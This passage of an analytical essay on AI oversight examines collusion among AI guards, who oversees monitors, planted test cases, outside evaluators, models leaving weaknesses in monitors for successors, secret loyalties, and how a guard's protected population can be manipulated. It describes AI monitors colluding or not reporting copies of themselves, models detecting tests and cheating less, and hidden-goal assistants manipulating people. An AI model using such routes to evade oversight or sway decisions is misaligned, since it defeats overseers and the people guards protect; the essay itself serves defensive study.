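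| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|
| Few systems have to take part | Many systems have to take part |
| It can succeed even if some refuse | One refusal is enough to ruin it |
| The systems have similar histories and aims | Their histories and aims differ or conflict |
| Any system can communicate with any other | Information passes only through limited channels |
| They deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do | Each makes a single decision and sees little of the others |
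| They all know that these conditions hold | They lack shared knowledge of their situation |

Drexler says good engineering already favours the conditions that make collusion harder. Someone who wants a reliable plan would have several systems propose alternatives and others look for faults, giving each only the information it needs for its task. People would choose among the plans, and separate systems would carry them out and monitor the work. Using a fixed model that starts afresh on every problem also gives more consistent answers.

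The argument depends heavily on the critics being different. If ten critics each have an independent 30% chance of exposing a deception, it survives about 3% of the time. If all ten react identically, it survives 70% of the time, as it would with one critic. The measurements by Kohli, Kim and others suggest that models from different companies are less diverse than they appear. A critic that shares the others' blind spot can't expose a deception that depends on it, though similar mistakes don't show that models would cooperate.

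Developers also don't always choose the arrangement Drexler recommends. They often build monitors from their own internal models, which are convenient and capable but closely related to the agents they watch. Agents that work on long tasks need memory, and teams of agents need shared records, but these features also create the repeated, visible interactions that make collusion easier. Limits on communication may fail too, as they did in the Hugging Face incident, whose agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another.

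Another objection is that similar systems may not need to communicate to collude. A guard that recognises actions by copies of itself could leave them unreported, and every copy could follow the same policy without exchanging messages. Khullar and colleagues note that researchers have proposed this as a way for scheming models to evade monitoring. The bias they measured probably has a different cause, but it also makes a monitor less likely to report an action it recognises as its own.

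Cahyono's results give some support to both sides. Collusion returned even when the newcomer used a different model, so different developers alone may not provide enough diversity. But the experiment had only two agents, which remembered earlier rounds and could see each other's verdicts. Drexler expects all three conditions to help collusion. Clearing the agents' memories stopped it, which fits Drexler's preference for systems that start afresh.

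Drexler's conditions can help developers choose guards, though meeting them doesn't guarantee that collusion will fail. A developer can give two guards different evidence, use models with different training and prevent them from reading each other's verdicts. A conventional program that blocks access to a file can add protection that doesn't depend on any model's judgment. To find out whether these steps have worked, the developer has to compare which cases each guard misses, because two guards can each have a low miss rate and still miss the same cases.

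## Who oversees the overseer

If an AI system needs an overseer because it may make mistakes or because someone may turn it against its principal, an AI overseer needs one too, for the same reasons. So does the overseer's overseer, and so on, in what philosophers call an infinite regress.

The main difficulty with using monitors to watch other monitors is that the number of layers is finite, so nothing watches the top one. Computing power is a smaller problem. OpenAI's monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it watches. If each further layer used 20% as much as the one below it, even an infinite number of layers would together use only 25% as much as the models (0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + …).

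Adding layers doesn't solve this either. OpenAI now runs four automated layers before people respond, but a layer that receives only the cases flagged by lower layers can't catch what they missed.

### People with the last word

The Etzionis raised the problem in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, under the heading "Who Will Guard the AI Guardians?" They proposed that people should have the final say over both the systems that do the work and the systems that oversee them, and that all of these systems should have an on and off switch. They reasoned that because society holds the people who build and use AI systems responsible for them, those people should also have the ultimate authority over them.

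People would choose the guards and decide what they were for, but the Etzionis thought it impossible for people to check every decision. Programmers would install some guards at the request of owners and users, while courts and law enforcement would use others, for example to find out who was liable for an accident.

AI companies do something similar today. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes monitors that read transcripts of agents' work and flag suspicious activity for human reviewers to judge. No person checks the activity that a monitor doesn't flag, so the monitor's judgment of it is final.

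Even on flagged cases, people may accept an automated system's judgment when their own judgment or other evidence should count for more. This tendency is called automation bias. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the predictable weaknesses of human oversight, along with alert fatigue, time pressure and manipulation by the model's output.

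Barrett and colleagues reviewed a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In it, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims of its own, partly because ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. The reviewers found the comparison with employees weak because AI systems act faster and on a larger scale, are more likely to fail in the same way at the same time, and may produce more than people can review.

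The Knight Capital failure shows how much speed matters. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. At the average rate at which Knight Capital lost money, 35 seconds would cost about $6 million. But someone has to give the order first, and OpenAI's staff have 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert is harmless. At the same rate, those 30 minutes would cost about $300 million. An off switch also can't reverse harm that has spread. In 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and switching off the system that sent it would not have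 repaired them.

A developer can make slow human responses less dangerous by having software stop the job at once and letting a person decide whether to restart it. But every false alarm then interrupts somebody's work, and a person who has restarted fifty harmless jobs will probably restart the next one without much thought.

People can also lose the knowledge they need to judge when to use the switch, even though it still works. Barrett and colleagues describe a team that starts by giving an AI model low-risk work such as documentation and unit tests. The model does well, so the team gives it more freedom and checks it less, until it writes most of the software and few people understand what it has written. This can happen even if nobody intends harm and the model behaves well. The reviewers consider this scenario highly plausible wherever strong controls are missing.

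The Etzionis' answer therefore works best for decisions that are few and can wait, such as which guards to run, what rules to give them and whether to restart a job after a halt. It is least suited to judging individual actions as they happen, the job developers have been giving to AI guards.

### A chain of trusted systems

In 2007, the researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed "Chaining God", a way to extend people's trust to AI systems they can't understand. According to a summary on LessWrong, an online forum, people would start with a system simple enough to understand and trust. That system would check whether a more advanced one was trustworthy, the second would check a third, and so on up to a system far more capable than any person. The chain of overseers therefore starts with people, who oversee the first system themselves. Keeping the steps small is meant to avoid the problem of the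 capability gap, because no overseer would have to judge a system far more capable than itself.

The weakness of a chain is that every link has to hold. Suppose each system has a 95% chance of judging the next one correctly, and the links are independent. The chance that all ten links hold is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

For the whole chain to be 95% reliable, each link would have to be about 99.5% reliable. Later checks can improve these odds if they catch a bad link in time for people to replace it.

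| Share of bad links that later checks catch and repair | Chance that a link is sound in the end | Chance that all ten are sound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 60% |
| Half | 97.5% | 78% |
| Four-fifths | 99% | 90% |

The kind of error mostly determines whether anyone can catch it later. If one system approves a successor that is merely careless, the successor may make visible mistakes, and the older system or a person can check it again. Rechecking requires developers to keep the older systems and the evidence behind each approval. They must also withhold from the successor any power to do irreversible harm until the rechecking is over.

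If the fifth system is trying to mislead people, it can approve a sixth that shares its aims, and the sixth can approve a seventh. Each approval looks like further evidence that the chain is sound, but all of them depend on the first bad one. The table's lower rows then cannot be reached unless somebody below the bad link can still examine the systems above it, which are further ahead of the examiner than the design intended.

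The assumption of independence is also doubtful. If all ten checks had exactly the same blind spot, they would fail together or not at all, and the whole chain would hold 95% of the time instead of 60%. But no later check would catch a failure, because every check would miss the same thing.

Armstrong accepted that the method had drawbacks. Each system could improve only as far as its predecessor could follow, so progress would be slow. The chain would also learn only from present human values, and he thought it unlikely to produce anywhere near the best possible future. A developer who followed the plan could easily fall behind one who didn't.

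A more immediate problem is that the plan needs a first system that people understand well enough to trust, and nobody can yet verify a large language model in the way James Anderson required of a reference monitor. Developers could start with a much simpler system, such as a proof checker, but the gap between it and a language model would already be too large for them to use one to determine whether the other is trustworthy.

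### Guards that check one another

The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up the same question in his 2007 Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* The title comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who warned that a wife whose husband has her guarded will start her affairs with the guards.

Hurwicz helped found mechanism design, the study of rules that lead people with their own interests to a result somebody wants, as in an auction. Designers of such rules assume that people make only the moves the rules allow, but bidders can also make forbidden moves, such as bribing the auctioneer. Somebody then has to enforce the rules, and the enforcers can make forbidden moves too.

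Hurwicz thought the series of guards could stop at any level where some people will enforce the rules without being watched, for instance because they think it right. There need not be many of them, as long as they keep the level below honest. The AI counterpart would be a guard with no reason to misreport, which LawZero hopes to build. However, it is hard to know whether one has found such a person or built such a guard.

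Instead of a series of guards, two guards can watch each other as well as the agent, so that neither is unwatched and no third is needed. This arrangement fails if both go wrong together. Two copies of one model may approve the same mistake, as METR found when its second AI analyst made the first one's account less accurate. They may also make the kind of bargain Tirole described between a supervisor and the person supervised.

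A monitor may also stop checking because there is usually nothing to find. If a worker always obeys the rules, a monitor gains nothing by checking, and one who dislikes the effort will report that all is well without looking. Once the worker realises this, monitoring no longer gives the worker a reason to obey. Paying a second monitor to watch the first doesn't solve the problem, because the second has the same incentive to skip the checks.

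The economist David Rahman offered a solution in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012). It works like this:

1. The principal usually tells the worker to follow the rules, but now and then secretly tells the worker to break them.
2. The monitor doesn't know which instruction the worker received.
3. The monitor reports what the worker did.
4. The principal pays the monitor a bonus if the report matches the secret instruction.

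The principal already knows the right answers in the cases planted to test the monitor, so nobody has to watch the monitor. This ends the regress of overseers without requiring the monitor to be inherently honest.

The bonus has to be large enough to make looking worthwhile. A lazy monitor who always reports good behaviour is right except when the principal has planted a violation. Looking therefore earns an extra bonus only in those cases, and it pays if

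bonus × share of planted violations > cost of looking

If checking a case costs the monitor $1 and 5% of cases are planted violations, the bonus for catching one must be more than $20, or more than $100 if only 1% are planted. The principal can make planted violations as rare as it likes by raising the bonus, but can't eliminate them. Rahman calls the result virtual enforcement because the worker almost always, but not quite always, obeys the rules.

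The incentive applies directly to the people who review alerts. Airports already use a version of it: software adds false images of weapons to X-rays of luggage and records whether the screener notices. An AI guard isn't paid, so the bonus has no counterpart after training. Planted violations can still measure how reliably it checks cases. A guard that ignores a tenth of the cases it should read has less than a 1% chance of catching 44 planted violations in a row, since 0.9^44 is about 0.0097.

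This calculation fails if the guard can tell the planted cases from the real ones, because it could then catch every planted violation and ignore the rest. The danger is realistic, since Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less often on one task when an added line revealed that it was a test. Planted cases are also hard to make realistic because they have to be harmless. For example, testers would not let an agent delete a real database to check the guard, and a copy of the database may have details that give it away.

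The method also depends on secrecy. A guarded system that has been instructed to misbehave might tell the guard about the instruction, and anyone who obtains the list of planted cases can help a bad guard pass. The principal therefore has to give the list at least as much protection as the guard.

### Examination by outsiders

A developer that runs all of these checks itself is assessing its own work. In September 2026, leaders of the main AI companies called for "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for hidden misbehaviour, supports the idea. Outsiders had often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which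 arose much earlier in development. Such tests also leave out the company's procedures and controls, which can matter as much as the model.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute a developer's specific safety claims. In November, monika_j and Hobbhahn applied this to monitoring and listed six claims that should be true of a developer's monitoring system. The first three concern whether it covers all internal use, whether it can detect a rogue agent, and whether the monitors themselves can be trusted.

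It helps to test these separately because a failure of one can undo the others. If monitors cover 90% of a company's internal use and would detect 90% of the rogue agents they watch, they would detect 81% overall. That assumes rogue agents are no more common in the unwatched 10%, but an agent that wants to avoid notice would go there if it could. Trust again raises the question of who oversees the monitor. A monitor may be able to recognise misconduct and still not report it, so a good score on capability tests doesn't establish trust. All this concerns whether anyone would notice an incident; monika_j and Hobbhahn leave sandboxes and blocking, which limit the damage, for separate treatment.

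*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how METR, an outside organization, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring over three weeks in July and August 2026.

So far, AI companies have chosen whether to admit outside evaluators and have set the terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, which is sending six people for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes the team's access as "scoped", but OpenAI has agreed that the team may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi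 Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but pointed out that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large developers of the most advanced models to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first state law to require this, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

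An examiner who depends on the company can become one more guard that someone has subverted. A company doesn't have to bribe anyone. It can choose a friendly evaluator, withhold the worst records or decline to invite a critic back. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, tries to prevent this. It calls for:

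- evaluators that AI companies neither own nor govern, and whose pay doesn't depend on what they find;
- several evaluating organisations at each company, free to say where they disagree;
- publication of methods and findings, and direct contact with the company's board;
- protection from lawsuits and loss of funding after an unflattering report;
- access equal to that of the company's own highly privileged employees.

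The second condition also calls for mutual checking, here among the examiners. The fourth, funding that continues after an unfavorable report, may be the hardest to meet, because somebody has to pay for the work and the signatories do not say who. They also say that embedded evaluation should add to other outside scrutiny, not replace it.

Examination also takes time. Six people, each working about a day a week, took three months to complete the DeepMind review. DeepMind had expected its safety case to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, so a three-month review that began on the day of publication would have finished only about a month before that period ended. An annual audit can show whether a company's procedures are sound, but the company may be using a different monitor six months later.

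### Guards that AI systems help to build

DeepMind's reviewers also found a problem that affects all four answers. DeepMind uses AI models to help build, test and interpret the safety systems that are supposed to constrain AI models. Barrett and colleagues call this "circularity". Their worry concerns two generations of models:

1. A model in everyday use inside the company writes or reviews part of the code for a monitor or a safety test.
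2. It leaves a small weakness there, which human reviewers accept because they have come to trust its work.
3. Months later, the company develops a more capable model and checks it with the weakened monitor or test.
4. The new model passes when it should have failed, or takes advantage of the gap.

The first model never does anything visibly harmful, and the company may have retired that model by the time the weakness matters. If the model left the weakness on purpose, it subverted an overseer that may not have been running yet. A mistake could leave the same weakness, though a model acting to help its successors would choose where to put it more carefully.

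This resembles Armstrong's chain without its safeguards. In his plan, people fully understand the first system, and each later system must pass a deliberate check. Here, no one has established that the first model is trustworthy, and it influences the next overseer as a by-product of ordinary programming.

The reviewers rated this route to severe harm as having low to moderate plausibility, but rising. They reported no case of it happening, and they had little access to DeepMind, so they were reasoning about how such a company works rather than describing events there. They also noted that evaluating the evaluators to detect the problem leads back to an infinite regress.

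A developer can still make parts of the oversight system independent of the models it oversees, without settling who oversees every overseer. People can keep the labelled test cases for new monitors where no model can access them, and can themselves check the small program that makes every action go through the monitor. A model from another company can also review changes to the monitor's code.

Outsiders can do all of this too, provided their tools come from a different company than the AI they are checking. But when METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, it used an OpenAI model to read the records of OpenAI's agents.

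## Whose preferences the guard protects, and how that group can be changed

Even if an examiner confirms that a guard follows its rule exactly, the guard can stop protecting the people its designers had in mind. This can happen when the rule refers to a group of people and the group changes.

Suppose a town of 100 adults has an AI system that manages its public land, and a guard that blocks any plan most residents oppose. Sixty residents want to keep a wood and forty want to replace it with a data centre, so the guard blocks the data centre. If opponents of the data centre are no longer a majority, the guard will let it through, even though its instructions haven't changed.

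### Standing, measurement and aggregation

A guard can't simply look up what "people" prefer. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, lists three decisions that anyone who builds a system to follow a group's values has to make:

- **Standing:** whose values count. The individuals with standing are the protected population.
- **Measurement:** how the system finds out what each of them values.
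- **Aggregation:** how it combines their values into one verdict.

Each decision can change the result. A driverless car that learns how to drive from its passengers gives standing only to them, so it may learn to go fast and pollute more. Baum cites a study in which the way a car was programmed changed its energy efficiency by 13%. How preferences are measured also matters. If a passenger drives fast but believes that people should drive slowly, her driving record and a questionnaire will give opposite results. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future, which found yearly discount rates ranging from −6%, which makes a future gain worth more than a present one, to infinity, which makes it worth nothing. Much of this variation seems to come from how the rates were measured.

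Designers can't leave these decisions to the group, because somebody first has to decide who is in it. In the United States and other countries, for example, women first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. Gabriel (2020) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that even if a system learns values from examples, someone still has to choose whose behaviour it learns from and whether to leave out people who are plainly unethical.

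### Coherent extrapolated volition

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a well-known answer to the question of whose preferences count. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI system should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we wish we were. He was describing a system that acts for humanity, not one that checks another system, but a guard that protects all of humanity would need the same kind of rule.

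The proposal starts with every human alive at the time. The system predicts what each of them would want after learning and thinking much more, and acts where these extrapolated wishes agree. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. The system also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

The starting group can later change its own membership. Yudkowsky would let the majority's extrapolated wishes decide whether to admit chimpanzees. The same procedure could let 80% of humanity exclude the other 20%, which he called "a real possibility". He still refused to add a bill of rights, because he thought programmers who fixed the outcome in advance would be taking over the world. The programmers could at most appoint a "Last Judge", who could look at the result and stop the system but not edit it.

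Yudkowsky also saw that designers could cheat by trying one definition after another until they liked the result, and called this gerrymandering. He suggested a limit of three attempts, which would give the designers log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future. Sixteen attempts would give them 4 bits, enough to pick one outcome from sixteen.

### Objections to starting with everyone alive

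Baum objects that a rule limited to the living could badly neglect future generations, who may vastly outnumber them. The living might care about their descendants, but studies generally find that people value future generations less than the present one. Baum also doubts that extrapolation always improves people's values. For example, the philosopher David Benatar thought carefully about procreation and concluded that it is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out.

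Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, defends starting with all living people. If people would decide on reflection that animals deserve a say, their extrapolated wishes can give animals one, whereas including animals from the beginning might make a mistake permanent. "All living people" is also a simple boundary that people could agree on without conflict. The article adds that animals, aliens and the dead can't withdraw their support if the designers leave them out.

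That last argument makes inclusion depend on the power to object, but the proposal also includes infants and tribes that have never heard of AI. Arbital's reasons for including them are that they will live in the future the system shapes and that ignoring them would be unkind. Both reasons apply equally to many animals.

A commenter on the same page doubts that the boundary is obvious. A rich person might want influence to follow existing power, a traditionalist might include everyone who has ever lived, and a parent of many children might include future people. Giving everyone alive equal weight would also greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

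Even if everyone has equal standing, the aggregation rule can give a few people enormous influence. Thomas Cederborg found an example in a version of the proposal in which representatives of different views negotiate. If they can't agree, a lottery makes one of them dictator. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. For the other 99%, the lottery is worth

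0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is slightly worse than getting nothing, so they would do better to give the 1% everything in exchange for a promise not to create the hell. In a 2023 Arbital note, Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to start negotiations from such a lottery.

Arbital also suggests a safeguard in case most people turn out to be selfish. The people who contributed to the project would get a yes-or-no vote, based on their extrapolated wishes and weighted by how much they contributed. If they rejected the result, the system would try again without the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would disregard everyone else if given unchecked power. This protects against a cruel majority but gives a small group a veto.

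### Four ways to reverse a verdict

In the town, option B can win in four ways without anyone changing the guard's instruction to follow the majority.

| Change | For A | For B | What B needs in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | |
| 25 supporters of A no longer count | 35 | 40 | More than a − b people removed |
| 21 supporters of B join | 60 | 61 | More than a − b people added |
| 11 people switch from A to B | 49 | 51 | More than (a − b) / 2 people persuaded |
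| Each supporter of B counts 1.6 times | 60 | 64 | A weight above a / b |

Here a and b are the original numbers of supporters. Removing 21 people would have been enough. Persuasion requires about half as many people because each person who switches takes a vote from A and gives one to B.

The first two changes affect standing, the third affects what the guard measures, and the fourth affects aggregation. Some are also harder than others in a large population. If eight billion people were divided 60 to 40, B's side would have to remove more than 1.6 billion opponents, add more than 1.6 billion supporters, or persuade more than 800 million people to switch sides. The weight it needs would still be just above 1.5, which someone with access to the guard's settings could set by editing one number.

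### Removing people

Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obey laws that forbid them to harm humans and require them to follow human orders. In the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), robots on the planet Solaria attack visitors without breaking these laws, because their makers have defined a human as someone who speaks with a Solarian accent. The robots do obey one visitor, who was born on Solaria and can still speak that way. The definition is a poor one even for the Solarians' own purposes, since the robots would treat anyone who can imitate the accent as human.

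If an AI system follows the values of whoever is alive, people have a motive to kill those whose values differ from their own. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, imagines two countries, one that spends its money on AI and one that spends it on weapons. The first builds a powerful AI system that follows the values of all living humans. The second then kills everyone in the first, and the system adopts the survivors' values. Large-scale killing is rare, and most countries would have little reason to do it for this purpose, but Baum worries that the stakes could seem high enough if the AI system could decide the future.

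A leader can also remove people from the protected population without harming them. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that leaders have always needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, some of whom might refuse an illegal order. AI systems that replace those people could be loyal to the leader alone. The leader might demand this openly, or someone at an AI company might build in a secret loyalty. That secret loyalty could then pass to later systems if the first one helps develop them.

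In the town, the mayor might cut the guard's list of residents down to the mayor and two deputies. If two of the three want the data centre, the guard will approve it by majority vote, even though the other 97 adults still live there. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it takes account of everyone it affects. The mayor's guard would have excellent direct alignment, so it would pass a test of whether it did what its operator wanted.

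### Adding people

It normally takes years to add 21 voters to a town. But if AI systems had votes, someone could copy one that supported B and have 32 after five rounds of doubling. After 33 rounds there would be about 8.6 billion, more than the number of people on Earth, provided there were enough computers to run them.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discussed this problem in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). Digital minds could reproduce much faster than people, so a society would find it hard to give all of them both an equal vote and the freedom to copy themselves.

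Exact copies of an AI system would add votes without adding independent judgment, just as a hundred guards that make identical mistakes are no better than one. That is a good reason to ignore the copies when a vote is meant to establish a fact, but not when it is meant to protect the voters' interests, because each copy might have a life that could go well or badly. Baum compares excluding AI systems merely because they would outvote humans to apartheid, under which South Africa's white minority denied the vote to the black majority. But giving every copy a vote could hand control to whoever makes the copies, and one successful attack on the software could change the values of every copy at once.

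An overseer can mistakenly count AI systems among those whose preferences matter, even if those systems have no legal rights. The AI analyst did this when it excused an agent's deception because other agents on a message board had approved it.

### Changing people's minds

To win by persuasion, B's side has to convince 11 of A's 60 supporters, fewer than one in five. The AI system that manages the land may be well placed to persuade them if residents also ask it about the wood. In the warden experiment, AI assistants with a hidden goal got the decision they wanted about two-thirds of the time when no guard was present.

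Baum uses "manipulation" for anything that changes a group's combined values to suit whoever makes the change, including acceptable persuasion such as teaching ethics and arguing honestly in public. People don't start with fixed moral views, and they need debate to improve them. Baum puts disinformation and the forced assimilation of minorities at the other extreme. These favour whoever has more money or power, rather than whoever has the better argument.

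Someone can also change what the guard measures without changing anyone's mind. A survey question about "new jobs on unused land" will find more support for the data centre than one that mentions the trees. And if a system learns from whoever interacts with it, a small group can dominate what it learns by taking part more than others. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and some of them quickly taught it to be obscene.

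### Changing the weights or the voting rule

A weight of 1.6 for supporters of B would be hard to defend in public, but a rule can have the same effect without mentioning B. Suppose the guard divides the town into five districts of 20 people and approves a plan if three districts support it. B's 40 supporters can win if the boundaries put 11 of them in each of three districts and the remaining seven in the other two.

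Designers might also have respectable reasons to weight people's preferences unequally, such as giving more say to wiser people. Yudkowsky strongly disliked that idea because it comes close to taking away some people's votes, and because programmers who defined wisdom themselves would be taking power indirectly. In Asimov's story *That Thou Art Mindful of Him* (1974), a manufacturer wants its robots to work out whose orders deserve the most weight, since a child shouldn't be able to overrule an expert. Two robots learn to judge people by their minds, character and knowledge, regardless of appearance, and conclude that they themselves are the humans who matter most.

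Weighting people by the strength of their preferences has a similar weakness. Shulman and Bostrom note that digital minds might have much stronger preferences than humans. Someone could then gain influence by building only a few minds that want B intensely.

When there are more than two options, the choice of voting rule can decide the result even if everyone has equal weight. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters:

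| Number of voters | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

- **Borda count:** each first choice earns 2 points and each second choice earns 1. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20.
- **Instant runoff:** C has the fewest first choices and drops out. A then beats B by 12 votes to 11.
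- **Ranked pairs:** most voters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is a circle. The rule drops the narrowest of these results, A's win over B, and B comes first.

All three are established methods, so a designer who knew the ballots could pick the winner and still give a reasonable justification for the rule.

Voters can exploit the rule too. Under the Borda count, if two of the nine people who prefer B falsely rank C last, C falls to 23 points and B wins with 24. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite each proved that, under common conditions, no voting rule removes every incentive to misreport preferences.

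### Whose judgments training already counts

AI companies choose whose preferences count whenever they train a model on people's ratings, including a model that later serves as a guard. Conitzer and colleagues say the ratings would ideally reflect everyone the system affects. In practice, developers have mostly recruited raters through online labour platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork.

Recruitment can give one group's preferences extra weight without making it obvious. If 60% of the population supports A and 40% supports B, but supporters of B are twice as likely to sign up, about 57% of the raters will support B. Chance also matters when panels are small. A panel of nine people drawn at random from the original population has about a 27% chance of having a majority for B.

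*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys how the ratings are then combined. The usual method assumes that raters are interchangeable and that their disagreements are errors around one right answer. When raters have different values, the method becomes a voting rule that nobody explicitly chose. With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, the common formula for turning comparisons into rewards ranks answers exactly as a Borda count would. This favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate.

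Training can then exaggerate a majority. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the model was equally likely to give either one before training. In the standard formula, the odds of A after training are

(0.6 / 0.4)^β

where β measures how strongly training pursues the reward. If β is 1, the model gives answer A 60% of the time, in line with the raters. If β is 10, it does so about 98% of the time, and the 40% who prefer B have almost no influence. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers go further by recording only the majority's choice for each comparison, so the minority's view never enters the data.

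The Borda count also has a weakness that involves no change to the people. Suppose the raters also see B′, a slightly worse version of B:

| Raters | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A | B | B′ |
| 40 | B | B′ | A |

A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and B′ gets 40. B now wins, although 60 of the 100 raters still prefer A to both B and B′. Language models often supply the candidates that raters compare, and they tend to produce many variants of the same answer. The model in training can therefore affect whose preferences win, even if nobody intends it to.

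In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) find that a small number of people usually make the important decisions in AI development, from whether to build a system at all to the choice of data, labels and objectives. They propose deciding democratically how much weight to give different groups, for instance through a council with expert advisers. That would make the weights easier to challenge, but someone would still have to decide who sits on the council.

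### Which changes count as subversion

A change that defeats the principal's purpose is subversion only if it came about because of its effect on the guard and the principal did not knowingly approve it. In the town, the residents together are the principal, and whether a change is subversion depends on who causes it and how.

| Cause | Change | Subversion? |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded system | It spreads false reports about the wood until 11 residents switch sides | Yes |
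| Guarded system | It answers residents' questions fully and accurately, and 11 switch | No |
| Guard's owner | The council adds 16-year-olds to the list after a fair referendum | No |
| Guard's owner | The mayor cuts the list to three people | Yes |
| Births, deaths and migration | Over ten years, 21 supporters of B move in for ordinary reasons | No |

Changes caused by the guarded system deserve the most suspicion. The guard exists to limit that system, and the limit is weak if the system can change what the guard protects. The system can do this without planning to. If its developers reward it whenever the guard approves its proposals, training may reinforce telling residents whatever makes approval more likely. Even accurate answers can mislead if the system learns which facts to leave out.

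Whether an owner subverts the guard by changing the group it protects depends on who the principal is. A private company may decide that its guard should serve only its own staff, and that is a correction if the guard never acted for anyone else. The mayor runs the town's guard on the residents' behalf and has no authority to exclude them. The Solarians owned their robots and approved the accent test, so they subverted the robots' laws only if those laws were supposed to protect all of humanity. Asimov's two robots are harder to classify because they changed the group by their own reasoning. If they honestly applied the standard they had learned, the manufacturer had specified it badly, but if they settled on their reading because it put robots in charge, they subverted the standard.

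The protected population's approval isn't always enough to justify changing who belongs to it, because the change may determine who gets asked. If the mayor asks only the three people on the new list, two of them will approve. Asking everyone who was a resident before the change avoids this problem, but the same rule would have let an all-male electorate deny women the vote forever.

Baum proposes three grounds for judging a change to the group: whether an existing collective decision, such as a law, supports it; whether it improves the rules for who has standing, how preferences are measured, or how they are combined; and whether it is right according to some other ethical theory. If only the living have standing, killing people is neutral on the second ground. Killing is usually illegal, but not necessarily in a dictatorship, where only the third ground might remain. So a guard that values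 only following the group's preferences has no reason of its own to object when someone changes the group by killing its members.

A guard that follows the preferences of living people should follow changes in the population from births, deaths and migration. Such changes become suspect when someone arranges them to influence the verdict. A company that houses 21 supporters of B in the town so that they will outvote the others is trying to subvert the guard, even if every new resident moves in legally. Governments have forcibly sterilised people to limit the size of certain groups, and Baum warns that someone could use such methods to shape the values of future AI systems.

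Past injustice can also bias a guard without subverting it. Baum argues that Indigenous peoples, who tend to give more weight to nature and future generations, would make up a much larger share of humanity if colonisers had not killed so many of them. A guard that gives every living person an equal vote would therefore give Indigenous peoples' views less weight than if those killings had not happened. The definition of subversion doesn't cover the killings, because the colonisers weren't trying to influence an AI system.

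## Whether the protected group can be fixed in advance

If newcomers, copies or a few persuaded residents can reverse a guard's verdict, the guard's designers might try to decide who belongs to the protected group before the guarded system starts work. They would have to choose what to fix and who, if anyone, may change it later.

### The argument for fixing the group

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

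1. The guard's rule picks out the people it protects by a description, such as "residents of the town".
2. A capable system can change who fits the description.
3. The system gains by doing so, because the guard then approves plans it would have blocked.
4. Designers should therefore put the description beyond the system's reach.

"What most residents want" is a description too, so the argument covers persuasion as well as changes in membership.

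For almost any large group, such as the world's eight billion people, designers cannot name every member in advance. They could name everyone in a small town, but the overseer would still need records to match names to people. Anyone who can forge those records can change whom the overseer protects without changing the list.

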